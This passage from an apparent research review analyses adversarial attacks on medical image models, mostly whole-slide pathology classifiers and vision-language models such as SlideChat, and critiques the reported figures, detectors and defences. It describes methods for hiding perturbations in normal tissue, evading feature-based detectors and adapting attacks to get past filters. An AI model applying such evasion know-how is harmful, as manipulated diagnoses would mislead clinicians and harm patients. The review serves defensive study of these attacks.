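The first term in the brackets comes from the misleading features, and the second from the extra attention, which pulls the slide's result towards that tile. The tile's initial weight aᵢ multiplies both terms. If two tiles are equally sensitive, one with 10% of the attention therefore has 100 times the effect of one with 0.1%.

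In most of the successful attacks, one or several altered tiles received extremely high attention, which Yao calls attention hijacking. The attack follows the gradient of the classification loss, which includes the path through the attention scores, so it raises a tile's weight whenever that helps produce the wrong answer, even though this is not an explicit objective. A high weight alone doesn't prove an attack, because Ye and colleagues describe attention becoming over-concentrated in ordinary use too.

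Stronger perturbations eventually worked less well because the altered tiles lost attention. A single FGSM step relies on the gradient at the original image, and a large step can reach a region where the attention score falls. If the score of a tile with 10% of the attention drops by 2.2, its weight falls to about 1.2% and its misleading features have little effect on the prediction. The decline in effectiveness is more likely a weakness of the one-step method, since an attacker allowed to change pixels by 25 units can still change them by 3. An iterative attack could also check after each step whether the tile was losing attention. Yao instead interprets the decline as a sign of "some innate robustness" in the model.

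Yao also added a second step that moves the altered tiles' attention back towards its original value. This keeps the tiles influential and makes the attack harder to spot on an attention map. The second step greatly reduced the extreme changes in attention, but it alters the pixels again. With both steps at the same strength, a pixel could change by about 5 units instead of 3.

The weakness also exists outside pathology. Slide models use multiple-instance learning, in which a set of items shares a single label. *Interpreting Vulnerabilities of Multi-Instance Learning to Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) proposes two attacks on such models in general, one of which computes a perturbation for a particular set.

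### One random tile

Liu and colleagues' attacker doesn't know the diagnostic task and picks a tile at random instead of using the attention weights. The researchers attacked CHIEF, PRISM and TITAN, three foundation models whose aggregators were already trained on whole slides. For each of six tasks, they trained small classifiers on the slide features and attacked 300 randomly chosen slides, always using a classifier that had not been trained on that slide. They altered one tile of 512 by 512 pixels per slide, with a stated ε of 4/255, and averaged the results over four repetitions.

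The accuracies before and after the one-step attack, FGSM, were as follows.

| Task | CHIEF | PRISM | TITAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, oestrogen-receptor status | 87.63% → 87.46% | 83.28% → 57.11% | 85.62% → 80.18% |
| Kidney cancer subtype | 96.39% → 93.64% | 89.95% → 44.42% | 94.50% → 79.12% |
| Lung cancer subtype | 93.14% → 92.27% | 93.06% → 54.51% | 96.18% → 85.33% |
| Tumour in lymph nodes (Camelyon16) | 84.31% → 51.34% | 95.30% → 45.39% | 98.32% → 41.78% |
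| Brain tumour subtype | 90.58% → 86.04% | 89.90% → 28.25% | 95.89% → 66.61% |
| Brain tumour, IDH mutation | 91.05% → 89.63% | 88.63% → 51.51% | 91.97% → 84.45% |

PRISM lost at least 26 percentage points on every task. CHIEF lost fewer than 5 on five of the six tasks but 33 on Camelyon16. The paper's abstract gives the worst loss as "up to 20%", far below the 62 points that PRISM lost on brain tumour subtypes. That figure may be left over from an earlier set of results.

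Under mean pooling, one tile in a thousand would have 0.1% of the weight, which would make a loss of this size very hard to explain. The aggregators must therefore give some altered tiles much more influence than their share of the slide. TITAN models the relationships between tiles, so a change in one can also affect how the others contribute. Liu and colleagues did not record the attention weights, and they acknowledge that they did not separate the encoder's weaknesses from the aggregator's.

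The small share also makes the change look smaller than it is. A 512 by 512 tile has about 262,000 pixels, about five times as many as the entire input of a model that takes 224 by 224 images. The attacker therefore changes as many pixels as in many attacks on smaller images.

### Doubts about the one-tile figures

It is unclear which magnitude budget the main results belong to. One of the four methods, MIM, works like BIM but carries over part of the direction of earlier steps. Its main results on Camelyon16 and kidney cancer match the appendix's values for 16/255, including the standard deviations, but not those for 4/255. For example, TITAN's accuracy on Camelyon16 is 42.28% in the main results and in the 16/255 column, but 50.92% in the 4/255 column. The other methods may have the same problem. The basic finding would still hold, because even 50.92% is a drop of 47 percentage points.

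FGSM also did more damage than BIM in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and task. BIM takes 20 steps and corrects its direction after each, so it should normally do more damage, and where it did less, it may have failed to find the best perturbation. MIM shows a similar sign of weakness. Raising its budget from 4/255 to 64/255 lowered PRISM's accuracy on Camelyon16 only from 58.81% to 56.80%, although a single FGSM step reduced it to 45.39% at a much smaller budget.

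A less worrying explanation is that the attacks maximise the change in the slide's features, which need not maximise the number of wrong diagnoses. If BIM changed the features more than FGSM but caused fewer errors, the optimisation worked but the loss was a poor proxy for misdiagnosis. To settle this, Liu and colleagues would need to report how much each attack changed the features.

The one-step attack, FGSM, has a further problem in its published form. Its loss is the squared change in the slide's features, and the gradient of that loss is exactly zero at the unaltered tile, so a single step from there would change nothing. Starting from a slightly randomised tile would solve the problem. Tiny rounding differences between two computations of the same features could also produce a nonzero gradient by accident. Neither appears in the published formulas and settings, but the code is public,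 so other researchers can check.

The success rates for TITAN are also hard to reconcile with its accuracy. On Camelyon16, FGSM's success rate has a standard deviation of 25.6 points, but the accuracy after the attack has one of only 0.6. TITAN misclassified fewer than 2% of the slides before the attack, so the two standard deviations should be almost equal.

A poorly optimised attack makes models look more robust than they are, which mainly affects the favourable results for CHIEF. A software error could instead have exaggerated the losses. Liu and colleagues' test of random noise as a defence is evidence against a simple error of that kind. When they added weak noise to every tile, accuracy stayed close to its original level, so recomputing the features did not by itself disrupt the diagnoses.

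They attribute the differences in vulnerability to model size. Encoder and aggregator together have about 29 million parameters in CHIEF, 465 million in TITAN and 1.2 billion in PRISM, and the larger the model, the more vulnerable it was. But with only three models, this order would occur by chance one time in six, and the three also differ in their training.

### More tiles or larger changes

In further tests with MIM, Liu and colleagues varied the number of altered tiles and the perturbation magnitude separately. For TITAN on kidney cancer, raising the magnitude sixteenfold, from 4/255 to 64/255, lowered accuracy only from 81.70% to 76.37%. Altering eight tiles instead of one lowered it from 79.73% to 26.80%. The first-order calculation, in which magnitude and altered area are interchangeable, therefore fails here.

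TITAN's results are better described by treating each altered tile as another chance for the attack to succeed. If these chances were independent, accuracy would fall from 79.7% with one altered tile to 67% with two, 48% with four and 24% with eight. The measured values were 65%, 44% and 27%. CHIEF lost more accuracy than this rule predicts and PRISM lost less, so the rule is not general. Where it holds, a larger slide gives an attacker who can test tiles in advance more potentially vulnerable ones to choose from.

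The researchers computed the changes to several tiles either together or one after another. The sequential attack needs less computing power and worked about equally well on Camelyon16. When eight tiles were changed on kidney cancer slides, the joint attack lowered the accuracy of CHIEF and TITAN by 7 to 9 points more than the sequential attack did, but PRISM did slightly worse under the sequential attack. Limited memory therefore weakens some attacks but does not prevent them.

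None of these tests directly measures dilution, which would require comparing the success of a one-tile attack on small and large slides. The researchers could make this comparison without running a new attack, because their slides already vary in size, up to the cap of 7,000 tiles.

### Why normal slides changed more easily

Camelyon16 includes tumour outlines, which made it possible to compare tiles showing tumour with tiles showing normal tissue. Liu and colleagues chose 16 random tiles from every slide that the model had classified correctly and attacked each tile separately. Attacks on normal slides succeeded more often than attacks on slides with tumour, whether the altered tile in the tumour slide showed tumour or normal tissue.

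The overall accuracies are consistent with this. The full collection has 239 normal slides and 160 with tumour, so labelling every slide "tumour" would give 40% accuracy. TITAN's accuracy under attack was 41.78%, about what one would expect if nearly all the normal slides became false positives and most of the tumour slides kept their correct label. The 57-point loss therefore probably consists mostly of false positives rather than missed cancers.

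Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the rule that a single tumour tile makes a slide positive, which produces the same asymmetry as in max pooling. This explanation is incomplete, because the attack only pushes the features away from their starting point, without targeting either "tumour" or "normal".

Alternatively, lymph nodes without tumour may resemble each other, so their features form a compact group and the classifier labels almost anything outside it "tumour". Researchers could test this by shifting the features of normal slides in random directions and counting how often the label changes. If random shifts also produced mostly false positives, the imbalance would come from the classifier's boundary rather than from false evidence of tumour in the altered tile.

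Altering a normal tile sometimes also made the model classify a tumour slide as normal, which Liu and colleagues find counterintuitive. Attention pooling would explain this, because an altered tile that the encoder represents as benign can draw attention weight away from the tumour tiles.

### One pattern on every tile

In June 2026, Wang and colleagues tested an attack that alters every tile of a slide instead of a few. They targeted SlideChat, a vision-language model that answers questions about whole slides. They computed a universal pattern on SlideChat's own tile encoder, CONCH, and added it to every tile. The encoder's features then passed through a projection layer to a language model, which also received a question, for example about the type of tumour. The researchers did not change the question or the language model.

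Accuracy across all the diagnostic tasks fell from 54.2% to 49.1%. It fell from 79.3% to 60.6% for oestrogen-receptor status and from 70.4% to 61.2% for progesterone-receptor status. Wang and colleagues conclude that the disruptions "accumulate" into wrong results for the slide rather than averaging out when the tiles are combined.

The results show that altering tiles can harm the slide-level result. They do not show that the harm grows with the number of altered tiles, because the experiment did not vary that number. The overall loss of 5 points is also small for an attack that alters the entire slide and uses the model's own encoder. By comparison, a pattern computed on a different encoder, UNI2-h, lowered the accuracy of a classifier using CONCH's features on single tiles from 95.6% to 78.9%.

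Some smoothing is therefore possible, but the low starting accuracy could also explain the difference. SlideChat got almost half the questions wrong before the attack, and replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower accuracy. Some correct answers may also have come from the wording of the questions and the language model's general knowledge, which changes to the image cannot affect. Asking the same questions without a slide would show how many answers depended on the image. Adding random noise of the same strength to the slides would show how much of the accuracy loss came from the attack's computed pattern rather than from any change of that size.

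The large drop in accuracy for oestrogen-receptor status may also be misleading. In the breast cancer collection that Liu and colleagues used, 77% of slides were receptor-positive. If SlideChat's test slides had a similar mix, a model that always answered "positive" would have come close to the original 79.3%. The attack might then have made the model answer "negative" more often without making it much worse at telling the two groups apart. Separate accuracies for positive and negative slides would show whether this happened.

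### Graph-based models

Some slide models connect the tiles in a graph instead of pooling them directly. Each tile is a node linked to related tiles, and the network passes information along the links before it grades the slide. An attacker can alter the tiles or the links. In *Adversary-Robust Graph-Based Learning of WSIs*, Heidari Gheshlaghi, Aryal and colleagues (2024) tried both attacks on PANDA, a collection of about 10,000 prostate biopsy slides with five grades of cancer.

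For the image attack, the researchers cut a slide into squares of 256 by 256 pixels, applied FGSM to each and put the slide back together. They computed the perturbation on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet photographs, whereas the graph models used features from CTransPath, a pathology encoder. The link attack added or removed connections in the graph according to their estimated effect on the loss. The researchers compared their own design, which includes a denoising step and a transformer, to a standard graph network and a graph network with attention.

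| Slides attacked (image attack) | Standard graph network | Graph attention network | Own design |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.88% | 77.18% | 81.34% |
| 10% | 75.25% | 76.13% | 78.64% |
| 25% | 74.56% | 75.44% | 78.58% |
| 50% | 73.81% | 74.31% | 77.89% |

The losses look small partly because at least half the slides in every test were unaltered. If accuracy on those slides stayed the same, the standard network's drop of 3.07 points with 50% of slides attacked corresponds to a drop of about 6 points on the attacked slides. The same calculation gives 16 points with 10% attacked, but the two figures should be about equal if the attacked slides were chosen at random.

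The training procedure could explain the discrepancy. Heidari Gheshlaghi and colleagues also trained their model on perturbed slides, so a larger share of attacked slides may have made it better at handling them. In that case, the table shows the combined effect of the attack and a defence. Training also complicates the results for the link attack, which the researchers describe as a poisoning attack, meaning that it alters data before training. With half the graphs altered, the link attack lowered the accuracy of the three models by 2.7 to 3.5 points.

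The researchers' own model kept the highest accuracy throughout, but it lost slightly more under the image attack than the other two graph models. It stayed ahead because it started higher, so the result is better evidence of accuracy than of robustness. The weak attack is another reason for caution, since a perturbation that confuses a classifier of everyday photographs may have little effect on a pathology encoder. The paper also gives no ε with its results. Attacking CTransPath and the graph network together, and altering every test slide, would be a much harder test.

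### Access to the pipeline

The attackers' access in these studies ranged from all the classifier's parameters in Yao's attack to none of the target's parameters in the image attack on graph models. The studies also used different models, tasks and attack budgets, so their results can't be used to measure how much each kind of access helped.

An attacker with access to the model's parameters also needs to predict which tiles the model will receive. Most of these experiments perturbed tiles that the software had already selected. Heidari Gheshlaghi and colleagues reassembled their slides and put the altered images through the tiling step again, but they don't discuss whether the second tile grid lined up with the first.

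Random tile selection would particularly hinder attacks that alter only a few tiles. MedGemma 1.5, for example, keeps at most 126 tiles per slide. If software drew 126 of 13,255 tiles at random, it would include a given altered tile less than 1% of the time, and at least one of 20 altered tiles about 17% of the time. An attack that adds a pattern to every tile would not depend on which tiles were drawn, so random selection can hinder Yao's attack without protecting against that of Wang and colleagues. Random selection also discards most of the tissue, so the model could miss a small tumour.

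### Slides and smaller images under equal conditions

No experiment described here compared attacks on slides and smaller images using the same encoder, the same kind of diagnosis and comparable attack budgets. Camelyon16 would suit such a comparison because it has labels for whole slides and outlines of the tumours. Researchers could train a tile classifier and a slide classifier on features from the same encoder. They could then cut regions of 100, 1,000 and 5,000 tiles from each slide and attack them all with the same method.

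One series of experiments should alter a single tile in each region, and another should alter 1% of the tiles. If dilution protects slides, the single-tile attack should succeed less often as the region grows, while the success rate of the 1% attack should change much less. The researchers would have to report false positives and false negatives separately and keep the visible tumour the same size in all regions, so that larger regions did not contain more evidence of cancer.

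The existing results can only be set side by side, because they differ in task and starting accuracy.

| Experiment | Share of slide altered | ε | Attacker's access | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao, CLAM, lung cancer subtype | Up to about 0.15% of tiles, those with the most attention | About 3/255 | Entire model | Large drop, shown only in charts |
| Liu and colleagues, PRISM, brain tumour subtype | One random tile, about 0.1% | 4/255 stated, possibly 16/255 | Encoder and aggregator | 89.90% → 28.25% |
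| Liu and colleagues, TITAN, Camelyon16 | One random tile, about 0.1% | 4/255 stated, possibly 16/255 | Encoder and aggregator | 98.32% → 41.78% |
| Liu and colleagues, CHIEF, kidney cancer subtype | One random tile, about 0.1% | 4/255 stated, possibly 16/255 | Encoder and aggregator | 96.39% → 93.64% |
| Wang and colleagues, SlideChat, all tasks | Every tile | 20/255 in the tile tests, probably the same here | Encoder | 54.2% → 49.1% |
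| Wang and colleagues, SlideChat, oestrogen-receptor status | Every tile | 20/255 in the tile tests, probably the same here | Encoder | 79.3% → 60.6% |
| Heidari Gheshlaghi and colleagues, standard graph network, prostate cancer grade | Every tile, on half the slides | Not given with the results | None; substitute ResNet50 | 76.88% → 73.81% |

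## Studies of detectors, defences and human readers

An attack that changes a model's answer can still fail if a person or program notices the alteration. Attackers favour the background because clinicians concentrate on the lesion. But software can check every part of the image equally closely, and the simplest statistical tests work best where the background is empty.

### Noise in flat fields and in tissue

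In a hypothetical example, an attacker changes every pixel by 16 grey levels, up or down with equal probability. A program then measures the variance (the mean squared distance from the average) in windows of 8 by 8 pixels. The windows are invented but plausible.

| Window | Variance before | Variance after |
|---|---|---|
| Black border, every pixel 0 | 0 | 64 |
| Bare glass, average 240, standard deviation 2 | 4 | About 240 |
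| Stained tissue, average 150, standard deviation 30 | 900 | 1,156 |

The variance of the black border rises only to 64 because pixel values cannot go below 0, so half the pixels stay at 0 while the others rise to 16. On bare glass, the measured variance of a window varies by chance by only about 0.7, so a rise from 4 to 240 is unmistakable. The tissue gains slightly more variance than the glass, but its standard deviation rises only from 30 to 34. Ordinary tissue windows differ from each other by much more, since some lie inside a uniform area and others cross the edge of a gland. A threshold that accepts normal tissue would therefore also accept the altered tissue.

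Smaller changes are harder to find. At ±1 grey level, the variance of the glass rises only from 4 to 5, and two scanners could differ by that much. The change would still be detectable in a black border that should contain only zeros. But many empty areas already contain some variation, because MRI scans have noise in the air around the body and file compression leaves faint patterns near edges. A hospital would therefore have to set the threshold separately for each type of scan.

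A slightly better test compares neighbouring pixels and can also find noise in tissue. Neighbouring pixels in a scan resemble each other because the lens blurs fine detail. If their correlation is 0.95, the difference between two neighbours in the tissue window has a variance of 2 × 900 × 0.05 = 90. Independent changes of ±16 add 512 to this, so the altered tissue stands out almost as clearly as a flat field does in the first test. The attacker could respond by changing all the pixels in each 4 by 4 block together. Only a quarter of neighbouring pairs then lie across a block boundary, so the average variance rises from 90 to just 218, and some types of tissue may differ from each other by that much.

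Normal tissue outside the lesion is therefore a better place than bare glass or a black border for an attacker to hide noise from both people and software. Slides have plenty of it, it receives less attention than the lesion, and its texture partly masks the noise. In a flat field, a radiologist may be able to see the change by narrowing the range of brightness on the display. If 64 grey levels are stretched across a display range of 256, a change of 16 levels looks like a change of 64.

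### Why medical attacks were easy to detect

Most published detectors examine a model's features instead of the pixels. In *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (2023), Yao, He and colleagues tried to explain why this works so well on medical images (this paper is separate from Yao's attack on slides). They cite a 2021 study by Ma and colleagues that detected altered medical images with 100% accuracy and found them much easier to detect than altered photographs.

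Part of the explanation follows from the way an attack lowers its loss. Take a network with two classes, and let zᵢ be one of the features in its last layer before the output, with weights w₀ᵢ and w₁ᵢ for the two classes. An attacker who wants the answer "class 1" lowers J = −ln p₁, where p₁ is the probability that the network gives to class 1. The gradient is

∂J/∂zᵢ = (1 − p₁) × (w₀ᵢ − w₁ᵢ).

The first factor shrinks during the attack but stays positive, and the weights don't change, so every step pushes a given feature in the same direction until the features lie far outside the range of normal images. With more than two classes, this holds only for features whose weight is largest for the target class. Yao and colleagues compared different attacks, and different steps of one attack, and found that the features moved in similar directions.

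The same mathematics applies to ordinary photographs, so it can't explain why medical images differ from them. To investigate the difference, Yao and colleagues ran a stress test that used BIM to raise or lower the average feature in a layer as far as possible within a budget of 1/256. The features of retinal photographs and chest X-rays changed much more than those of ordinary photographs, a sensitivity that makes medical models easy to fool but also makes attacks on them easier to detect.

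Attacks such as PGD and BIM keep taking full-size steps for as long as the loss can fall, even after the diagnosis has changed. An attacker who stopped as soon as the diagnosis changed would probably leave a weaker trace. Detection rates for standard attacks may therefore overstate how well a detector would do against such an attacker.

These detectors use features computed from the whole image. Moving the perturbation from the lesion to the background would not hide it if it still changed the features as much. However, none of the experiments varied the perturbation's location or used pathology images.

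### An attack that hides its features

Yao and colleagues then built an attack that avoids this trace. They first modelled the features of unaltered images from the target class, layer by layer, as a mixture of bell-shaped distributions. Their attack searches for a change that produces the wrong diagnosis. To keep the altered image's features in a normal range, it penalises changes more the further they move those features from the nearest of these distributions.

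They tested it on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and brain CT scans against six detectors. Three measure how unusual an image's features are: kernel density, Mahalanobis distance and local intrinsic dimensionality. Two more, a support vector machine and a neural network, learn to separate the features of altered and unaltered images. The sixth, Bayesian uncertainty, switches off random features and measures how much the answer varies.

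The table gives results for PGD without and with the hiding penalty, at 1/256. "Caught" is the share of altered images a detector flags when its threshold is set so that it also flags 10% of unaltered images.

| Detector | Retina, AUROC | Retina, caught | Chest X-ray, AUROC | Chest X-ray, caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 0.994 → 0.734 | 98.6% → 13.2% | 1.000 → 0.823 | 100% → 50.5% |
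| Mahalanobis distance | 1.000 → 0.042 | 100% → 0% | 1.000 → 0.000 | 100% → 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.996 → 0.732 | 98.6% → 35.5% | 1.000 → 0.491 | 100% → 1.5% |
| Support vector machine | 0.998 → 0.231 | 99.5% → 0% | 1.000 → 0.058 | 100% → 0% |
| Neural network | 1.000 → 0.586 | 100% → 8.2% | 1.000 → 0.337 | 100% → 0% |
| Bayesian uncertainty | 0.619 → 0.359 | 9.1% → 0% | 0.492 → 0.262 | 22.7% → 0% |

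The hidden attack still produced the attacker's intended diagnosis in 99.5% of retinal photographs and 90.9% of chest X-rays. It used the smallest change an ordinary image file can store, so a detector that works perfectly against standard attacks may offer no protection against it.

Some of the lowest scores are less damaging than they look. An AUROC of 0.000 means that the detector ranked every altered X-ray as more normal than every unaltered one, so it still separated the two groups perfectly, but in reverse order. A detector that also flagged images for being suspiciously typical would have caught all the altered ones. An attacker could respond by aiming for an average distance instead of the smallest possible one, but Yao and colleagues tested neither this defence nor the response. They also trained the detectors only on standard attacks, so retraining them on hidden ones might recover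 some of the lost performance.

The hiding attack requires a lot of access. In the main test, the attacker knew the classifier's parameters, though not the detector's. In a harder test, with a perturbation budget of 4/256, the attacker knew only the type of network and trained a substitute on the same data. In that test, hiding lowered the attack's success against ResNet-50 from 83.2% to 68.2% on retinal photographs and from 85.8% to 76.4% on chest X-rays. Two of the detectors remained useful on the X-rays. Their AUROC fell only from 0.926 to 0.894 for kernel density and from 0.954 to 0.859 for Mahalanobis distance.

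Feature detectors also react to images that are unusual for reasons other than an attack. Yao and colleagues inserted artificial lesions at random positions in images and used their measure of normality to look for them. It separated the images with lesions from the originals with an AUROC of 0.849 to 0.997, depending on the lesions and the type of image. They present this as a possible second use, but it is a problem for a hospital that wants to detect attacks, because false alarms would be most common for patients with rare findings.

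### Detecting one fixed pattern

The most recent detector results concern pathology. Wang and colleagues trained networks to recognise tiles that carry their universal pattern, UTAP. A network with 0.69 million parameters detected 99.66% of altered tiles and correctly classified 98.69% of unaltered ones. A larger network with 17.42 million parameters reached 99.78% and 99.52%, respectively.

These rates are good for one tile but produce many false alarms on a slide. On a slide with 13,255 tiles, the average in Yao's data, the smaller network would wrongly flag about 174 tiles and the larger one about 64. A hospital would therefore need a rule based on the share of flagged tiles. If the pattern is on every tile, nearly all of them will be flagged and the slide will be easy to recognise. If an attacker alters 20 tiles, the attack will add about 20 alarms to the smaller network's 174, and ordinary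 differences between slides could easily hide that increase.

A fixed pattern on every tile is detectable even without a trained network. Software can average all the tiles of a slide, pixel position by pixel position. The tissue differs from tile to tile, so its contribution mostly cancels. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 40, the average of 13,255 independent tiles varies by only 40/√13,255, or about 0.35 grey levels. The pattern is the same on every tile, so values of up to 20 would remain clearly visible. An attacker who spread 50 unrelated patterns over the slide would still leave an average pattern of about 2.8 grey levels. The test would fail against an attack on 0.1% of the tiles, which shifts the average by at most 0.02 grey levels.

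Attacks on slides differ in how easily software can detect them. An attacker can use a universal pattern without obtaining the patient's slide, but the pattern repeats thousands of times across the slide, which makes it easier to detect. An attack on a few tiles leaves little for a slide-wide test to find, but it needs a separate perturbation for each tile. This holds whether the perturbation lies on cells or in the gaps between them.

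Wang and colleagues do not report testing their detector against a pattern computed to evade it. Since the detector is a neural network, an attacker with access to it could add its output to the loss, much as Yao and colleagues added their penalty. The published rates show that software can recognise a known attack, but not how well it would do against an attacker who knows about the detector.

Wang and colleagues propose rescanning the glass slide after a detector raises an alarm. If the new scan passes the test, someone probably altered the file after the first scan. If it fails, staff scan a reference slide known to be clean. An alarm on the reference slide suggests a problem with the scanner; otherwise, the patient's slide is suspect. An attacker might have marked its glass or coverslip with a nanoscale pattern before the laboratory used it. They describe this attack but don't test it,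 and the pattern would have to work wherever the tile grid fell.

Rescanning the glass slide has an advantage over every detector, because the slide is a second copy of the evidence that an attacker on the network can't reach. Radiology has no such copy, since another X-ray would expose the patient to more radiation and produce a different image.

### What human readers noticed

Ghosh and colleagues asked three medical interns, supervised by a senior doctor, to rate images from MedFocusLeak and two earlier attacks. The interns saw 30 cases for each type of scan and attack, and gave each case three scores from 1 to 5.

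| Attack | Harm done by the altered text | Image quality | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedFocusLeak | 3.94 | 3.5 | 3.75 |
| M-Attack | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| FOA-Attack | 3.3 | 1.5 | 2.8 |

On the image quality scale, 5 means the altered image is indistinguishable from the original, and 3 means "noticeable perturbations yet still interpretable". An average of 3.5 is closer to the second description, so these scores don't support Ghosh and colleagues' conclusion that the attack is stealthy enough "to deceive human experts". The interns were rating quality relative to the original, so they could notice differences that a doctor without the original might miss. They also knew they were looking at attacks.

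The ratings are weak evidence about the effect of location, because MedFocusLeak differs from the other two attacks in more than where it puts the perturbation. Separate scores for each type of image would have been more useful. If noise is easier to see on a uniform background, CT slices with black surroundings should have scored lower than skin photographs, but the published average could hide such a difference.

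Foote and colleagues tested a pathologist on 20 tumour tiles that their network had classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. Without knowing the correct answers, the pathologist labelled the originals and the altered copies twice, to allow for inconsistency. The pathologist scored 17 and 18 out of 20 on the originals, and 18 both times on the altered copies.

The attack fooled the network on all 20 tiles without any measurable effect on the pathologist's labels. However, the sample is small, and with 18 correct out of 20, the true rate could lie between about 68% and 99%. Every tile contained tumour, so a reader who always answered "tumour" would have scored 20. Foote and colleagues also did not ask whether anything looked wrong with the images, so their result shows that the tumour was still recognisable, but not whether a pathologist would have noticed the change.

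The three radiologists who read Zhang and colleagues' lung images also gave diagnoses and did not search for alterations. In routine work, readers have no original for comparison and usually no reason to suspect an attack, but they do have the patient's history, earlier scans and tools for changing magnification and contrast. They may also see the model's answer before forming an opinion, which could influence their diagnosis even if they see nothing wrong with the image.

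The safeguard Wang and colleagues recommend most strongly relies on comparing the software's output with the pathologist's own assessment. They argue that UTAP misleads only the software, so a disagreement would expose the attack. This works only if the pathologist examines the slide independently. It fails if the hospital uses the model to decide which slides a pathologist will see, or if the model predicts something that people can't judge by eye, such as a mutation. Wang and colleagues did not test their images on any human readers.

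A more realistic study would mix altered and unaltered cases without showing readers the originals for comparison. One group of readers would report as usual, and another would know that some images might be altered. The altered cases would be split equally between perturbations on the lesion, on normal tissue and on an empty field, all with the same budget and area. If half the cases were altered, about 194 independent judgements per location would be enough to distinguish a reader who is right 60% of the time from one who is guessing.

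### Blurring and shrinking the image

Defenders can also try to remove the perturbation without detecting it. Wang and colleagues tested a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail from a tile before it reaches the encoder. The filter largely restored the accuracy lost to UTAP.

The filtering also removed detail that matters for diagnosis. Wang and colleagues express the loss as numerical aperture, which measures how fine a detail a microscope lens can resolve. Their three filters lowered it to about 0.123, 0.049 and 0.025, whereas a 20× scanner lens typically has one of around 0.75. For green light (wavelength 0.55 µm), these values correspond to losing every pattern that repeats at intervals shorter than 4.5, 11 and 22 µm. A small nucleus is about 7 µm wide, so the mildest filter would keep its outline but blur the texture inside it, while the other two could merge neighbouring nuclei.

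Wang and colleagues call this loss clinically unacceptable. It would be unacceptable for a pathologist, but the software could blur only the copy that goes to the model and show the pathologist the original. The drawback would then be a less accurate model. Judging how serious that is would require the model's accuracy on blurred tiles without an attack, which their account of the experiment doesn't separate from the other results.

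The filter had a more serious weakness. When the researchers recomputed the pattern with the filter in place, the new pattern stayed within the same small range but survived the blurring. Accuracy fell sharply on all seven encoders, though the paper shows these accuracies only in a chart. The result agrees with the earlier calculation for an attacker who allows for averaging.

Shrinking the input is another possible defence. Yao and colleagues attacked a classifier for brain CT volumes and found it more vulnerable than their classifiers for 2D images. Halving each side of the volumes, which left one-eighth of the values, made the classifier considerably more robust. The square-root rule predicts an increase in robustness by a factor of about √8, or 2.8, at equal budget.

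The comparison between CT and flat images is weak evidence about size, because the networks and diagnoses also differed. The comparison between full and shrunken volumes is better evidence. However, the attack budgets were very small, from 0.01/256 to 0.2/256 of the value range. The difference between CT and flat images was most marked at 0.02/256. Even if the value range covers 4,096 grey levels, a change of that size is only about a third of one level, and saving the scan would erase it. Yao and colleagues also don't report how much diagnostic accuracy fell with the smaller volumes.

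### Random noise and image reconstruction

Liu and colleagues tested a defence against their own attacks that adds random noise of at most ±1/255 to every tile before the slide is encoded. On Camelyon16 and the kidney cancer slides, the noise weakened the attacks and kept accuracy close to its original level. They give the results only in a chart.

It is surprising that such weak noise helps. In the linear approximation, the effects of the perturbation and the noise on the loss simply add. The perturbation is four times as large as the noise, so the noise should change the loss only slightly and not cancel the perturbation's effect. If the noise does restore the diagnosis, the attack must depend on very exact pixel values. That fits the other signs that Liu and colleagues' attacks were not well optimised. A stronger attack might withstand a little noise.

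An attacker can look for such changes by averaging the gradient over many random draws of the noise. This is the usual way to test a random defence, but Liu and colleagues describe their work as preliminary and don't report such a test. With ten draws per step, their slowest attack would take about 20 minutes per slide instead of two. It would also help to compare adding noise only to the altered tile with adding it only to the other tiles. If the defence works by disrupting the perturbation, only noise on the altered tile should restore the diagnosis.

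Ghosh and colleagues tested MedFocusLeak against two defences, Gaussian noise and ComDefend. ComDefend compresses an image with one neural network and rebuilds it with another to remove small perturbations. The paper's text gives approximate misdirection scores for two models but doesn't specify which defence they belong to. The table lists them alongside the scores without a defence.

| Model | MedFocusLeak, no defence | MedFocusLeak, with defence | M-Attack, no defence | M-Attack, with defence |
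|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwenVL | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| BioMedLlama | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.21 |

These results seem to be weaker evidence than Ghosh and colleagues suggest that their attack, MedFocusLeak, withstands defences. On BioMedLlama, its score of 0.32 is barely above the 0.2 to 0.3 that the judge was instructed to give an answer with no meaningful change. The defence also lowered both attacks' scores by nearly the same amount on each model, 0.24 on QwenVL and about 0.36 on BioMedLlama. MedFocusLeak stayed ahead because it started higher, so confining the perturbation to the background gave it no visible advantage against the defence.

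For GPT-5 and Gemini, Ghosh and colleagues report only that MedFocusLeak's images remained more similar to the originals than M-Attack's did. This doesn't show whether the defence corrected the models' answers. Noise and compression can also change a model's description of an unaltered scan, so without testing the defences on unaltered scans, it is unclear how much of the remaining misdirection comes from the attack and how much from the defence. They also report no version of the attack that takes either defence into account.

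### Changing the model

Robustness tokens protect the encoder without altering the image. They are a few extra inputs that a vision transformer processes along with the tile. Developers train them to keep the encoder's features stable under attack without changing its parameters. Wang and colleagues trained a separate set for each encoder and then applied UTAP.

| Encoder | No attack, without tokens | No attack, with tokens | UTAP, without tokens | UTAP, with tokens |
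|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | 97.4% | 97.3% | 12.3% | 14.4% |
| Virchow | Not given in the text | Not given in the text | 24.5% | 19.9% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 96.4% | 97.2% | 48.7% | 10.0% |

The tokens barely helped UNI2-h and made the other two encoders more vulnerable. Prov-GigaPath had withstood the transferred pattern best of the three without them, but with them its accuracy fell to about chance level for nine classes. Wang and colleagues had computed the pattern on UNI2-h without the tokens, so an attacker who took them into account would probably do at least as well.

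Wang and colleagues suggest that the additional parameters created a new weakness. The tokens may also have been trained against a different kind or strength of attack from the one tested here. Repeating the test with smaller perturbation budgets would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the tokens worked at 1/255 but failed at 20/255, the problem would lie in their training, and training them with stronger perturbations might solve it.

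Adversarial training changes the model's parameters. It succeeded in Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues' tile experiments, but at perturbation budgets far below UTAP's, and Heidari Gheshlaghi and colleagues' graph model showed no clear gain in robustness on slides. Wang and colleagues propose using UTAP patterns to "vaccinate" encoders but report no experiment testing this.

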